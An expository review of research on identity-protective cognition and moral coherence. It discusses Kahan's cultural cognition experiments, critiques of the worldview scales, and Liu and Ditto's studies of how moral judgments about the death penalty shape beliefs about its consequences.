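# Identity-protective cognition: when factual beliefs follow values in moral and political disputes

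## What does it mean for factual beliefs to follow values?

Identity-protective cognition is a tendency to accept or dismiss evidence according to whether it fits the prevailing beliefs of one's group. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) propose that it explains why Americans with different political outlooks disagree about whether burning fossil fuels warms the planet, or whether a ban on concealed handguns lowers crime. People's answers to these seemingly empirical questions often line up with their values, and psychologists, political scientists and philosophers have long argued about why. People's factual beliefs may partly shape their values, or their values may shape their factual beliefs.

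### The death penalty as an example

In May 2015 Nebraska's legislature overrode the governor's veto and abolished capital punishment. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, opens with that debate because each side claimed that both morality and the evidence supported its position. Advocates of abolition said the death penalty was not pro-life and did not deter crime. Governor Pete Ricketts said it was consistent with Catholic teaching and public safety. In the statements the paper quotes, neither side granted that executions might be wrong but effective, or just but ineffective.

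Ordinary Americans show a looser form of the same tendency. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 66% of 3,554 adults favored the death penalty for murder and 32% opposed it. An appendix, *Views of administration of capital punishment* (2026), gives supporters' and opponents' beliefs separately. The party columns below include independents who lean toward a party.

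| % who say that … | All who favor | All who oppose | Republicans who favor | Republicans who oppose | Democrats who favor | Democrats who oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the death penalty is morally justified for a crime like murder | 90 | 26 | 94 | 38 | 86 | 24 |
| it deters serious crime | 50 | 17 | 59 | 33 | 38 | 12 |
| safeguards against executing the innocent are adequate | 32 | 11 | 42 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
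| Black and White people are equally likely to receive it for similar crimes | 60 | 24 | 81 | 61 | 32 | 13 |

Supporters of the death penalty are about three times as likely as opponents to believe that executions deter crime. But only half of supporters believe this, and only a third think the safeguards are adequate, so many Americans favor the death penalty without believing that all the facts support their position. Party also matters, but more for some beliefs than for others. On deterrence, supporters and opponents differ by 26 percentage points within each party. On racial fairness, party matters more than a person's position on the death penalty. Republicans who oppose it are almost twice as likely as Democrats who favor it to think that the courts treat the races alike.

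The dispute over the death penalty contains a factual question and an evaluative one. The factual question is whether executions deter murder. Since the alternative to execution is usually a long prison sentence, the answer depends on how many murders the threat of execution prevents beyond those that the threat of prison would prevent anyway. The evaluative question is whether the state may justly kill a murderer. Someone who thinks murderers deserve death could still favor executions after learning that they deter nobody, and someone who thinks the state must never kill a prisoner could still object after learning that executions save lives.

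Whether the death penalty deters murder is a contested fact, meaning that evidence could settle the question but opposing moral or political groups hold opposing beliefs about it. So far the evidence has not settled it. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed more than three decades of American studies and concluded that they were "not informative" about whether capital punishment raises, lowers or has no effect on homicide rates. None of the studies accounted for the severity of other punishments for murder, and none established how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution. That risk is hard even for researchers to calculate, because states had executed only 15% of the people they had sentenced to death since 1976.

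A later analysis, *Estimating the effect of death penalty moratoriums on homicide rates*, compared each of four states that halted executions with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other states built to resemble it. Homicides fell after the halt in all four states, though by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. This is some evidence against a large deterrent effect, but it does not show that there is no effect, and the 2012 committee had warned against drawing that conclusion from a failure to find one.

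Confident beliefs about whether execution deters crime, in either direction, go beyond what the research can support. People must base them on something else, perhaps general ideas about how criminals respond to threats or their moral view of execution. The National Research Council committee addressed only the factual question.

### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

In a 1941 essay included in *Facts and Values*, the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson (1963) gave the standard account of how disagreements in belief and in attitude combine in one argument. Two people disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that cannot both be true and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favors something that the other disfavors or favors less, and neither is content to leave the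 other's attitude as it is. Such attitudes cannot both be satisfied, as when two friends want to dine together but like different restaurants.

People can argue about attitudes without disagreeing in attitude. If two people differ over whether most voters will favor a tax, they disagree in belief, and the belief is about what other people want.

Most moral arguments involve both kinds of disagreement. Stevenson imagines a union that says workers ought to earn more and a company that says they ought not. The two sides may disagree in belief about the cost of living or how much the company can afford. They also disagree in attitude, since one is for the raise and the other against it. Stevenson thought the attitudes dominate, for two reasons. First, attitudes determine which facts are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will agree but call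 this irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's mind about the raise. Second, attitudes determine when the argument ends. It ends if the company agrees to the raise, even if the company still disputes the union's figures on living costs, but goes on if both sides accept all the same figures and the company still refuses.

Readers can use this distinction without accepting the rest of Stevenson's philosophy. Stevenson was an emotivist, who thought moral language expresses and influences attitudes more than it describes anything. Many other philosophers think a moral judgment is a belief that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* explains both views. On either view, a person's judgment that execution is unjust is different from their estimate of how many murders it prevents.

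Stevenson held that science could settle moral disputes only to the extent that shared beliefs would produce shared attitudes. Anyone who says it could always settle them must assume that science can always produce complete agreement in belief, and that this would always bring agreement in attitude. Stevenson considered this a useful working maxim, because it keeps people looking for errors of fact, but he thought it had no proper basis in what anyone knew. Two people might share every belief, make no mistake in reasoning and still differ in attitude because of temperament, upbringing or social position. He declined to say whether that was likely.

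In his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics", the economist Milton Friedman guessed that disinterested citizens in the Western world, and especially in the United States, differ over economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences. He thought progress in economics could in principle remove such differences, whereas people could ultimately only fight over differences in basic values. His example was the minimum wage. He thought both sides wanted workers to have a living wage, but supporters predicted that a legal minimum would reduce poverty, while opponents predicted that it would increase poverty by putting people out of work. Friedman added that his judgment about the source of these disputes was an empirical claim, which evidence could overturn.

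Philosophers have mostly questioned whether shared beliefs would lead to shared attitudes. Research on identity-protective cognition raises a more basic problem for Friedman's hope, because people who start with different values may not come to share the beliefs at all.

### Two directions of influence

In Friedman's picture, a person learns what a policy does and then judges it. The influence can also run the other way, when a person who already approves or disapproves of the policy comes to believe that its effects are correspondingly good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that Stevenson thought beliefs and attitudes affect each other. One of its examples is drinkers who want one more beer and so persuade themselves that the pub closes later.

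If opponents of the death penalty oppose it because they think it fails to deter crime, good evidence of deterrence should change some of their minds. But if they think it fails to deter crime because they already oppose it, they will resist the same evidence, and those who accept it may still oppose executions for other reasons.

A survey like Pew's cannot show whether factual beliefs follow moral views or the reverse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own survey findings. People who call the death penalty both wrong and ineffective may simply be consequentialists who oppose it because they have concluded that its results are bad. Another factor, such as the newspapers a person reads, might also produce both the belief and the moral judgment. To find the direction, a researcher has to change one and see whether the other changes, as Liu and Ditto did in experiments on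 moral coherence.

The influence of wishes on belief is usually called motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants instead of the most accurate one. Most later work builds on the account that the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She used the term more broadly, for reasoning that serves any goal. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Only directional goals produce motivated reasoning in the narrower sense.

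According to Kunda, a person with a directional goal still tries to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and gives up the desired conclusion if no such case is available. The bias enters when the person searches for evidence. Someone who wants to expect success at university will recall past successes more readily than failures, and may work out a theory of why people with their own personality do well. Each piece of the case may be true, but the person doesn't notice that, with a different wish, they would have recalled different memories and perhaps built an equally good case for the opposite conclusion. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she took from other psychologists.

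This makes motivated reasoning hard to detect, both for the person doing it and for researchers in the laboratory. During the 1970s, critics pointed out that every experiment said to show it had another explanation. People might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions were more plausible given what they already believed. Kunda thought research on the mechanisms could answer the critics. The same objection has come up again in the study of politics, where people on opposite sides nearly always start from different beliefs.

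### Why a mistaken belief can pay

Kunda's account explains how a wish can shape a belief, but not why anyone would wish for a particular answer about nuclear waste or the climate. Kahan and colleagues argue that incentives explain this.

An ordinary citizen loses almost nothing by being wrong about the facts in a political dispute. One person's mistaken belief about climate change or gun laws doesn't change policy, because that person's vote, purchases and conversations have too little influence, so the risk they face is the same whether the belief is true or false. *science communication vs soul craft (2011)*, a blog post, gives the example of a university professor in Massachusetts and an oil-rig worker in Oklahoma, neither of whom can affect the climate by getting the science right.

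Once a position on some fact has become a sign of loyalty, a person who takes the other side's position may lose the trust of peers, standing in the community and even work. It therefore makes sense for each individual to attend to the evidence that supports the group's belief. This takes no scientific skill, since anyone can tell what their friends think. But when everyone does it, society is slow to recognize dangers that threaten all its members, and no individual can fix this by thinking differently. Kahan and colleagues call the outcome a "tragedy of the science communications commons", after the shared pasture that each herder has reason to overgraze.

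Suppose that a citizen has one chance in ten million of tipping a decision, and that the better policy would be worth $10,000 to that citizen. Getting the facts right is then worth a tenth of a cent to them, and almost any social penalty outweighs it. But if the policy is worth $10,000 to each of 300 million people, the expected benefit is $300,000 for a citizen who cares about everyone else too. The argument therefore works best for people who give little weight to remote benefits to strangers, or who never think about them while reading the news. That probably describes most people most of the time, but this is an assumption about psychology.

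People can also benefit from stating their group's position without believing it. Someone who doubts the position could avoid every penalty by keeping quiet, or by repeating the expected view to friends and pollsters. The incentive argument shows that sharing the group's beliefs would be useful, but only evidence can show whether people actually come to share them.

Kahan and colleagues themselves limit the argument's scope, because very few facts ever become symbols of group identity. Americans do not divide along political lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether cell phones give off dangerous radiation. On these questions, people at every level of scientific understanding mostly form beliefs that fit the best evidence, and Kahan and colleagues see every reason to think that more capable people use their ability to do better still. In Science News' *Depolarizing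 climate science*, Kahan called the climate dispute "sort of a weird, exceptional situation". The argument also cannot be used to predict which facts will become symbols, or therefore where the next such dispute will arise.

Researchers have three main explanations for cases where people's factual beliefs match their values. The first is identity protection, in which people defend the beliefs that mark them as members in good standing of their group. The second is moral coherence, in which people who judge an act wrong in itself tend to believe that it also has bad consequences, even when no group identity is at stake. The third is that people trust different sources, so they can each weigh the evidence honestly, without wanting a particular answer, and still reach very different conclusions.

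## How do cultural values shape what people see as fact?

To test whether people defend their group's beliefs, researchers must first decide which groups matter. Political party is the obvious choice in the United States, but some of the best-known experiments start from an older idea in anthropology, that people fear whatever threatens their preferred way of organizing society. The term "cultural cognition" refers to identity-protective cognition studied through people's views of how society should be ordered, mostly in disputes over risk.

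### From *Risk and Culture* to two scales

The idea that cultural values shape what people see as fact comes from *Risk and Culture* (1982), in which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky treated disputes about danger as part of a longer argument about the ideal society. Douglas had already sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is the degree to which people depend on one another instead of relying on themselves. "Grid" is the degree to which sex, age, family or office determines what each person may do and own.

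In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan finds two claims in that theory. The first is that beliefs about danger can strengthen or weaken a way of life. If a community believes that people who break its rules expose everyone to harm, it has a further reason to punish them. If it believes that its leaders' activities are harmful, those leaders lose authority. The second is that people are drawn to whichever beliefs about danger support the way of life they favor.

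Douglas and Wildavsky's main example was the environment. Individualists like commerce, which would face new restrictions if everyone agreed that industry was dangerous, so they tend to dismiss the danger. People who value rank also tend to dismiss it, because they hear claims of danger as an accusation that those in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians who favor collective life already suspect industry of producing unjust inequality, so they readily believe that it also harms the environment.

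This does not explain why any individual would adopt the group's beliefs. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people hold such beliefs because the beliefs sustain their way of life. Many social scientists distrust explanations of this kind, since a benefit to the group does not by itself give a member any reason to believe something. Kahan looks instead to ordinary psychological processes within individuals. One possible explanation is the incentive argument, which holds that people risk losing friends if they doubt what those friends believe.

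Measuring the ways of life proved difficult. In the early 1990s Karl Dake, a former doctoral student of Wildavsky's, used survey data from San Francisco and Oakland to build separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, and later added a fourth for fatalism. Other researchers found that people's answers to items on the same scale were often inconsistent. People also commonly scored high on rival scales, such as hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the theory makes no definite prediction about what such people will fear.

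Kahan and his collaborators replaced the four scales with two, each running between opposite ends. Participants say how far they agree or disagree with a list of statements like these:

| End of the scale | Sample statements |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." "The women's rights movement has gone too far." |
| Egalitarian | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society." |
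| Individualist | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." "Private profit is the main motive for hard work." |
| Communitarian | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." "Sometimes government needs to make laws that keep people from hurting themselves." |

A person's cultural worldview is their position on both scales together, so nobody can be classed as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. The full version of the scales has 30 statements, and the short version has 12. Kahan reports good internal consistency in American samples. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as answers to the items on a scale agree more closely, was 0.84 for the short hierarchy scale and 0.76 for the short individualism scale.

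Twelve of the 17 statements on the full individualism scale favor individualism and only five favor community, so people who tend to agree with any survey statement will look like individualists. The short scales avoid this problem because they have three statements for each end.

Kahan's scheme also differs from the older theory in how it describes people with strong ranks and weak group ties. Douglas and many of her followers expected these people to be fatalists, who think it pointless to guard against any danger. Kahan instead puts the "Marlboro Man" there, a rancher who resents outside interference but rules over a household and ranch hands with fixed roles. This rancher would dismiss warnings about methane from cattle and worry a lot about sexual deviance. Kahan admits to never having understood why fatalism should count as a way of life.

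### Which outlooks go with which fears

The sharpest divisions are between groups that differ on both hierarchy and individualism. Hierarchical individualists tend to doubt that climate change or nuclear waste is very dangerous and to think that private guns prevent crime. Egalitarian communitarians tend to believe the reverse. On matters of sex and social order, the division is more often between hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists. For example, hierarchical communitarians are more likely than egalitarian individualists to believe that abortion endangers a woman's health.

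Kahan and Braman (2006), in *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy*, stress how odd it is that people's beliefs about gun control go along with their beliefs about global warming and the health risks of abortion, since none of these questions has any logical bearing on the others. If people judged each question only on its own evidence, it would be surprising for their answers to cluster so neatly. As with the Pew survey, though, shared news sources could produce the same pattern, so experiments provide better evidence.

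### The same scientist, expert or not

People who know they cannot judge the science themselves could ask what most experts think. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested whether this keeps values from shaping factual beliefs. They asked 1,500 American adults to imagine advising a friend who was undecided about climate change, nuclear waste disposal, or laws that let citizens carry concealed handguns. The friend had found a book on the subject. Participants saw the author's photograph, a résumé with elite degrees and posts, and an excerpt from the book. The researchers had written two excerpts for each author, one presenting the risk as high and the other as low, and randomly assigned participants to one of them. Participants then said whether they agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

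When the climate scientist wrote that humans were dangerously warming the planet, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When the same man with the same résumé wrote that the evidence was too weak to support that conclusion, hierarchical individualists were more willing to accept him than egalitarian communitarians were. The two groups also split widely over the criminologist who wrote about handguns, and somewhat less over the nuclear engineer.

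If people count only scientists they agree with as experts, they will also differ over what experts think. In the study's survey, 78% of egalitarian communitarians said most expert scientists agree that global temperatures are rising, compared with 19% of hierarchical individualists. The researchers compared the survey answers with reports from the National Academy of Sciences, which had endorsed the evidence on warming, judged deep burial of nuclear waste to be safe, and found the evidence on handgun laws inconclusive. No cultural group's answers matched all three reports more closely than the other groups' answers did.

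The experiment varied the scientist's conclusion and found that participants judged his credentials by it. Random assignment rules out explanations based on the scientists' looks or credentials, but the experiment could not show why participants rejected a scientist whose conclusion conflicted with their values. They may have wanted him to be wrong. They may also have already thought that the evidence for warming was poor, which would give them an honest reason to doubt a scientist who called it strong, much as most people would doubt an astronomer who announced that the moon was hollow.

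### The same protest, peaceful or threatening

In a second experiment, reported in *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) asked about 200 American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit brought by protesters against the police for breaking up a demonstration. The police said the protesters had been threatening people and blocking their way into a building, while the protesters said they had only been arguing passionately. Both sides agreed that the key evidence was a video, which participants could watch for themselves.

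Everyone watched the same video, but half were told that the crowd was protesting abortion outside an abortion clinic. The other half were told that the crowd was outside a military recruitment center on a college campus, protesting "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then barred openly gay and lesbian people from the armed forces. The Cultural Cognition Project, the research group Kahan belongs to, says it had trouble finding footage that fit both stories because the two kinds of protester usually look different. It eventually used scenes from 90 minutes of film shot in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when members of the anti-gay Westboro church visited and drew large crowds of counterdemonstrators. Judges and lawyers who saw the video in a trial run believed whichever story they were told.

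The jurors disagreed about physical facts, such as whether protesters had screamed in people's faces. The two groups furthest apart on sexual morality gave opposite answers depending on the protesters' cause, according to a passage of the paper reprinted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Hierarchical communitarians mostly denied that anti-abortion protesters had blocked the entrance, while egalitarian individualists said they had. When the protesters stood for gay rights, hierarchical communitarians said they had blocked the same entrance, and egalitarian individualists overwhelmingly denied it. The other two groups' answers shifted in similar ways.

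This reversal is stronger evidence than a simple disagreement would have been. A shared expectation of trouble at abortion clinics, where protesters had a history of blocking doors, might have affected how Americans in 2012 interpreted an ambiguous scene, but it would have moved all the jurors in the same direction. The result can be explained without any motive only if each side expects worse behavior from its opponents than from its allies. That is quite possible, and each side may sincerely believe it.

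The small sample is a more serious weakness. About 100 people heard each story, so even if the four outlooks were equally common, only about 25 people with each outlook would have heard it. A study this small can detect large effects but can't estimate their size precisely.

Later work suggests that the distortion has limits. In a study covered in PsyPost's *Political partisanship appears to have a surprisingly powerful influence on how people remember events*, Trump voters who watched a video of a protest were more likely than others to report burning or broken windows that the video had not shown. But voters of all kinds had similar memories of what the video did show.

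*Partisan Vision* describes an even more constrained task, in which participants counted the writing errors in a text. Democrats found an average of 9.7 errors when they thought Democrats had written it and 9.9 when they thought Republicans had. Republicans found 8.1 when they thought their own party had written it and 8.4 when they thought the other had. A smaller replication found slightly larger differences, but with much more uncertainty. In every comparison, partisans found more errors in the text attributed to their opponents, but the difference was less than one error. Counting errors leaves little room for interpretation, and the result probably doesn't affect anyone's friendships, so a small effect here is compatible with the theory. It is still evidence against the idea that partisans see everything differently.

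### A vaccine and a moral quarrel

*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2010), by Kahan and four colleagues, examined a medical question that few people can judge for themselves, whereas the protest study concerned conduct that anyone can recognize. Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sexual contact and can cause cervical cancer. American health officials had recommended vaccinating girls at 11 or 12, but by the time of the study political opposition had stopped all but one state from requiring the vaccine for school. Some parents objected on moral grounds, thinking that vaccinating a young girl against a sexually transmitted disease would condone or encourage sex before marriage, a worry that has no bearing on whether the vaccine has dangerous side effects.

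The researchers divided about 1,500 American adults into groups. One group read no arguments about the vaccine, another read balanced arguments for and against it, and others read the same arguments alongside the names and photographs of invented advocates, whose appearance and publications suggested a particular cultural outlook. People with hierarchical and individualist values tended to think the vaccine riskier than egalitarian communitarians did, and reading balanced arguments widened this gap. The gap grew further when the advocate who seemed to share a participant's values argued the position the participant would have expected, and it shrank when the advocates swapped positions.

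The most useful part of the design is that it changed the speakers while keeping the arguments the same. The result suggests that people were partly asking what someone like them would think. This fits identity protection and honest differences in trust about equally well, since people may find like-minded advisers more reliable. The original disagreement over the vaccine's safety could also reflect moral coherence. Someone who disapproves of giving the vaccine to girls may come to think it dangerous, whatever their friends believe.

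### How well do the scales measure worldviews?

All three experiments sort people by the two scales, so interpreting the results depends on whether the scales measure something different from ordinary politics and from each other.

Kahan describes the two dimensions as cross-cutting, and the short scales yield uncorrelated components in a principal component analysis. That is weaker support than it sounds, because the basic form of the method always produces uncorrelated components. The raw scores are correlated. Johnson and Swedlow (2020), in *Comparing cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures to each other*, tested several worldview measures on the same Americans and also collected earlier results. Kahan's first American samples showed a correlation of about 0.3 between hierarchy and individualism. Later samples gave about 0.4, and some gave more than 0.5. An Australian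 study found only 0.22, whereas one American study found 0.74, which means the two scales shared more than half their variance. So in the United States hierarchy and individualism increasingly go together, and fewer people fall in two of the map's corners than the diagram suggests.

If the two scales were merging into one, the result would probably look much like the left-right divide. The Cultural Cognition Project has defended the two scales against this objection. It puts their correlations with political conservatism at a modest level, around 0.4 for hierarchy and 0.25 for individualism. It also argues that a single left-right scale misses disputes between egalitarian individualists and hierarchical communitarians, the two groups that reacted so differently to the protest. Party and ideology predict beliefs well only among people who know a lot about politics, whereas the worldview scales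 also divide people who know little. These are advantages if they hold up, but they are weakest in the samples where the two scales correlate most strongly with each other.

The scales also explain only a limited amount. Johnson and Swedlow asked people how much risk ten hazards posed to them personally. After controlling for demographic differences, Kahan's scales improved predictions by a medium amount for climate change, by a small amount for air crashes, Ebola, gun control and abortion, and by less than the usual threshold for a small effect for the other five. A rival set of scales from Jenkins-Smith's group, which refines Dake's approach, had at least a small effect for all ten. Neither set was consistently better at predicting the direction of people's beliefs. Questions about personal risk may understate the influence of culture, since people can think that climate change threatens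 the world without feeling at risk themselves.

The measures have performed worse outside the United States (Lord, 2018). Douglas herself complained that Kahan's felt American, especially in how they depicted hierarchy, which draws heavily on race and sex. In *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, Lord developed new scales for Britain. After interviews and a pilot survey, Lord gave the candidate items to a nationally representative sample of 1,533 people and kept nine for hierarchy and six for individualism. These items broadly predicted risk perceptions in the expected pattern, including when Lord controlled for left-right ideology.

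The evidence from South Korea concerns Jenkins-Smith's measures, which have three statements for each of four worldviews. Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Cultural Maze*, compared 558 people in Arkansas with 1,374 in Seoul. In Seoul, people's answers to the hierarchy statements were not consistent with one another. The worldviews also predicted environmental concern and political ideology less well there than in Arkansas. This is not direct evidence about Kahan's two scales, though there is little reason to expect them to work better there.

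Kahan expected this. He thinks the underlying outlooks may exist everywhere, but researchers must write new items for each country because a statement about "welfare cheats" will not mean the same thing to a Swede as to an American. He also thinks the same outlook need not produce the same fears, since hierarchy has a different history with guns in England than in the United States. Both points are reasonable, and Lord's results support the first, but the two points also make the theory hard to refute. A defender can blame the items if a scale fails abroad, or history if the scale works but the predicted fear does not appear.

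### Do worldviews cause the beliefs?

The experiments so far varied the scientist's conclusion, the protesters' cause or the advocate's appearance, but not anyone's worldview. They compared people whose worldviews already differed. These people also differ in what they have read, whom they trust and what they believed beforehand, and any of those differences could explain the results.

Lord ran a further experiment on 594 people to test whether a change in worldview changes beliefs about risk. Some of them read material meant to make them more egalitarian, combined with a reminder of their own death, which some psychologists think makes people cling to whatever values are on their minds. The two groups ended up with the same average scores on hierarchy and individualism, and with the same perceptions of risk. Because the treatment didn't change people's worldviews, the experiment could not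 test the causal claim, and the failure suggests that the claim may be hard to test with a few minutes of reading.

The anthropologist Steve Rayner went further, arguing that worldviews belong to institutions, so the same person might think like an individualist on a trading floor and like an egalitarian at a meeting of volunteers. Kahan doubts this, but he suggests a test that nobody had tried when he wrote, which is to move people at random between such settings and see whether their fears change.

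Another approach is to change what a fact seems to imply for people, without changing their values. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues did this in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. All of them judged the same scientific information about climate change, but some had first read about geoengineering, the use of technology to cool the planet, which appeals to people who admire human ingenuity and dislike limits on industry. Among those who had, the cultural groups disagreed less about whether the climate science was valid. The geoengineering material didn't make the science any sounder, so something other than the evidence must have affected people's judgment. But group loyalty need not be the cause. People who fear new regulations may resist any finding that seems to require them, and resist it less when they hear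 of another remedy.

In *A Conceptual Critique of the Cultural Cognition Thesis* (2016), the psychologist Sander van der Linden raised the more basic objection that the thesis is circular. Anyone who agrees with the questionnaire's statement that government regulations are "almost always a waste of everyone's time and money" is likely to reject the claims people use to justify regulations. If researchers call the first answer a worldview and the second a factual belief, then use the worldview to explain the belief, they may only have measured the same political attitude twice.

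Kahan had already answered part of this objection. He treats people's responses to the statements as signs of a disposition that can't be observed directly, much as a cough and a fever are signs of an infection. The signs are bound to resemble the attitudes they predict, and the test is whether they also predict something new. The experiments pass that test better than the surveys do, since no item on either scale concerns whether a crowd in Cambridge blocked a door. But even in the experiments the overlap is considerable. One hierarchy item is the claim that "blacks, women, homosexuals and other groups" want special rights, so the scale partly measures what people think of the cause that half the jurors believed the crowd supported. The protest experiment is good evidence that disliking a cause changes what people see its supporters do, but a plain question about gay rights and abortion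 might have predicted the same result without a theory of culture.

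## Do moral judgments change beliefs about consequences?

Moral coherence, unlike cultural cognition, does not depend on belonging to a group. Psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto have tested whether people's moral judgment of an act is enough to change what they believe the act will do.

### Why beliefs about consequences would give way

Liu and colleagues build on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs and feelings clash, and adjust them until they fit. Moral questions produce many such clashes, because an act that seems wrong in itself can have good results. In the footbridge dilemma, for example, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing several people is to push a large man into its path. Most people say pushing him would be wrong. This judgment is deontological, or based on the act itself,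 whereas a consequentialist judgment is based on the results.

Liu and colleagues expect people facing such dilemmas to get rid of the conflict, whereas psychologists who study them usually assume that people choose one side and accept its drawbacks. A gut feeling that pushing the man is wrong is hard to change, so people change their beliefs about the consequences. A person might begin to doubt that one man's body could stop a trolley, or might imagine his pain more vividly. The dilemma then disappears, because the person believes that pushing him would be cruel and probably wouldn't work.

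The theory allows that people also revise their moral views when they learn new facts. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes moral views and factual beliefs as influencing each other. It adds that people often construct factual justifications for a moral view after adopting it, then remember those justifications as their original reasons.

### Beliefs about acts that people think wrong

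*What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013) provides the main evidence, from three studies. The first used artificial dilemmas like the footbridge case, the second was a survey about real controversies, and the third was an experiment on the death penalty. Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* reports that 1,567 visitors to a website run by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt took the survey, which asked about four practices. Conservatives generally accept two of these, capital punishment and the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists. Liberals usually accept the other two, embryonic stem cell research and the promotion of condoms in sex education. Participants rated how wrong each practice was on a scale from one to seven, and whether it would still be wrong if it achieved its aims. Then they estimated its costs and benefits.

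On all four issues, the more wrong people thought a practice was in itself, the fewer benefits and more drawbacks they expected from it. People who thought condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease were less likely to believe that condoms prevent them, and more likely to believe that promoting condoms encourages teenagers to have sex.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern for marijuana, vegetarianism, casual sex and several other subjects. People who thought same-sex marriage inherently right were more likely to expect economic benefits from legalizing it, and less likely to expect it to lead to legal polygamy. Even in the footbridge dilemma, those who thought it wrong to sacrifice the man judged him less likely to stop the trolley and expected him to suffer more. Political parties and churches have no position on whether the man would stop the trolley, so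 group loyalty is unlikely to explain that result.

In Pew's 2026 figures, about 38% of American adults either favored the death penalty without saying that it deters serious crime, or opposed it while saying that it does. Liu and colleagues' claim that few people recognize that a morally good act can have bad effects is therefore too strong, at least for the death penalty. Moral and factual beliefs can be strongly correlated across a population even when many people combine them in the less common way. Visitors to a website about morality may also have more consistent opinions than other people.

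The correlation was stronger among people with stronger moral convictions, people who considered themselves well informed, and conservatives. In a commentary for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan stressed that the difference between conservatives and liberals was modest and that the pattern was clear in both. He added that arguments about consequences often depend on contested evidence and guesses about how people will behave, so people can easily bend them to fit the conclusion they want.

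In a University of Chicago dissertation, Cao (2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgments without making them more accurate. Their confidence was an especially poor guide to accuracy when the facts conflicted with a belief they held on strong moral grounds.

### Essays about morality that moved beliefs about facts

Like Pew's survey, these correlations cannot show which belief came first. Liu and Ditto tried to exclude people who oppose a practice only because they think it fails, by asking whether the practice would be wrong even if it worked. But this question is hard to answer for someone who is sure the practice doesn't work, and some participants may have ignored the "even if" and given their overall opinion. The footbridge result has the same weakness, because anyone who doubts the man would stop the trolley has a good reason not to push him.

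Liu and Ditto therefore tried to change people's moral views in an experiment and checked whether their factual beliefs changed too. They asked participants for their moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment, gave them an essay to read, and asked again. One version of the essay argued that the death penalty is inherently moral, and the other that it is inherently immoral. Neither mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other benefit or drawback.

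The essays changed people's moral judgments in the intended directions, and their factual beliefs changed to match. Participants who read an argument that capital punishment is immoral became more likely to believe that the state would execute innocent people, and less likely to believe that executions prevent crime. Those who read an argument that it is moral came to expect more benefits and fewer drawbacks.

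Unlike the survey, this result is evidence about whether moral judgments influence beliefs about consequences or the reverse. If people only reasoned from consequences to moral judgments, an essay that never mentioned consequences would not have changed their beliefs about deterrence. The researchers decided which essay each group read, so the difference between the groups' factual beliefs began with the moral argument, not with the newspapers people read or the friends they have.

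In their later account of the experiment, Liu and colleagues describe the direction of these changes but not their size, so the experiment is better evidence that moral judgments can change factual beliefs than that they change them by much. It also measured beliefs right after the essay, whereas most people have held their opinions about the death penalty for years. No direct replication seems to have been published, which is a weakness because so much of the theory depends on this finding.

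Liu and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Ames and Lee. All participants read the same story, in which interrogators foiled a terrorist plot using some information they had coerced from a prisoner and some they had not. Participants who thought harsh interrogation morally acceptable rated the coerced information as more valuable. Giving everyone the same facts about the case improves on a survey. But participants already had their own moral views, and those who already believed that coercion produces reliable information might have found it acceptable for that reason.

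### Could the readers have been reasoning well?

Even if the moral argument did change readers' beliefs about deterrence and wrongful executions, they need not have wanted those beliefs to be true. Someone newly persuaded that executions are unjust might infer that a state willing to carry them out is also careless about whom it convicts. More generally, practices that most people consider wrong, such as lying and cruelty, often do have bad results. If so, learning that a practice is wrong gives a person a little evidence that its results are bad, and it is sensible to adjust one's beliefs accordingly.

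This explanation is more convincing for wrongful executions than for deterrence, although participants' beliefs about crime prevention changed too. Whether a potential murderer fears execution depends on what that person knows and cares about, and very little on whether the penalty is just. An unjust penalty could breed contempt for the law and so cause more crime, but probably few participants had this in mind.

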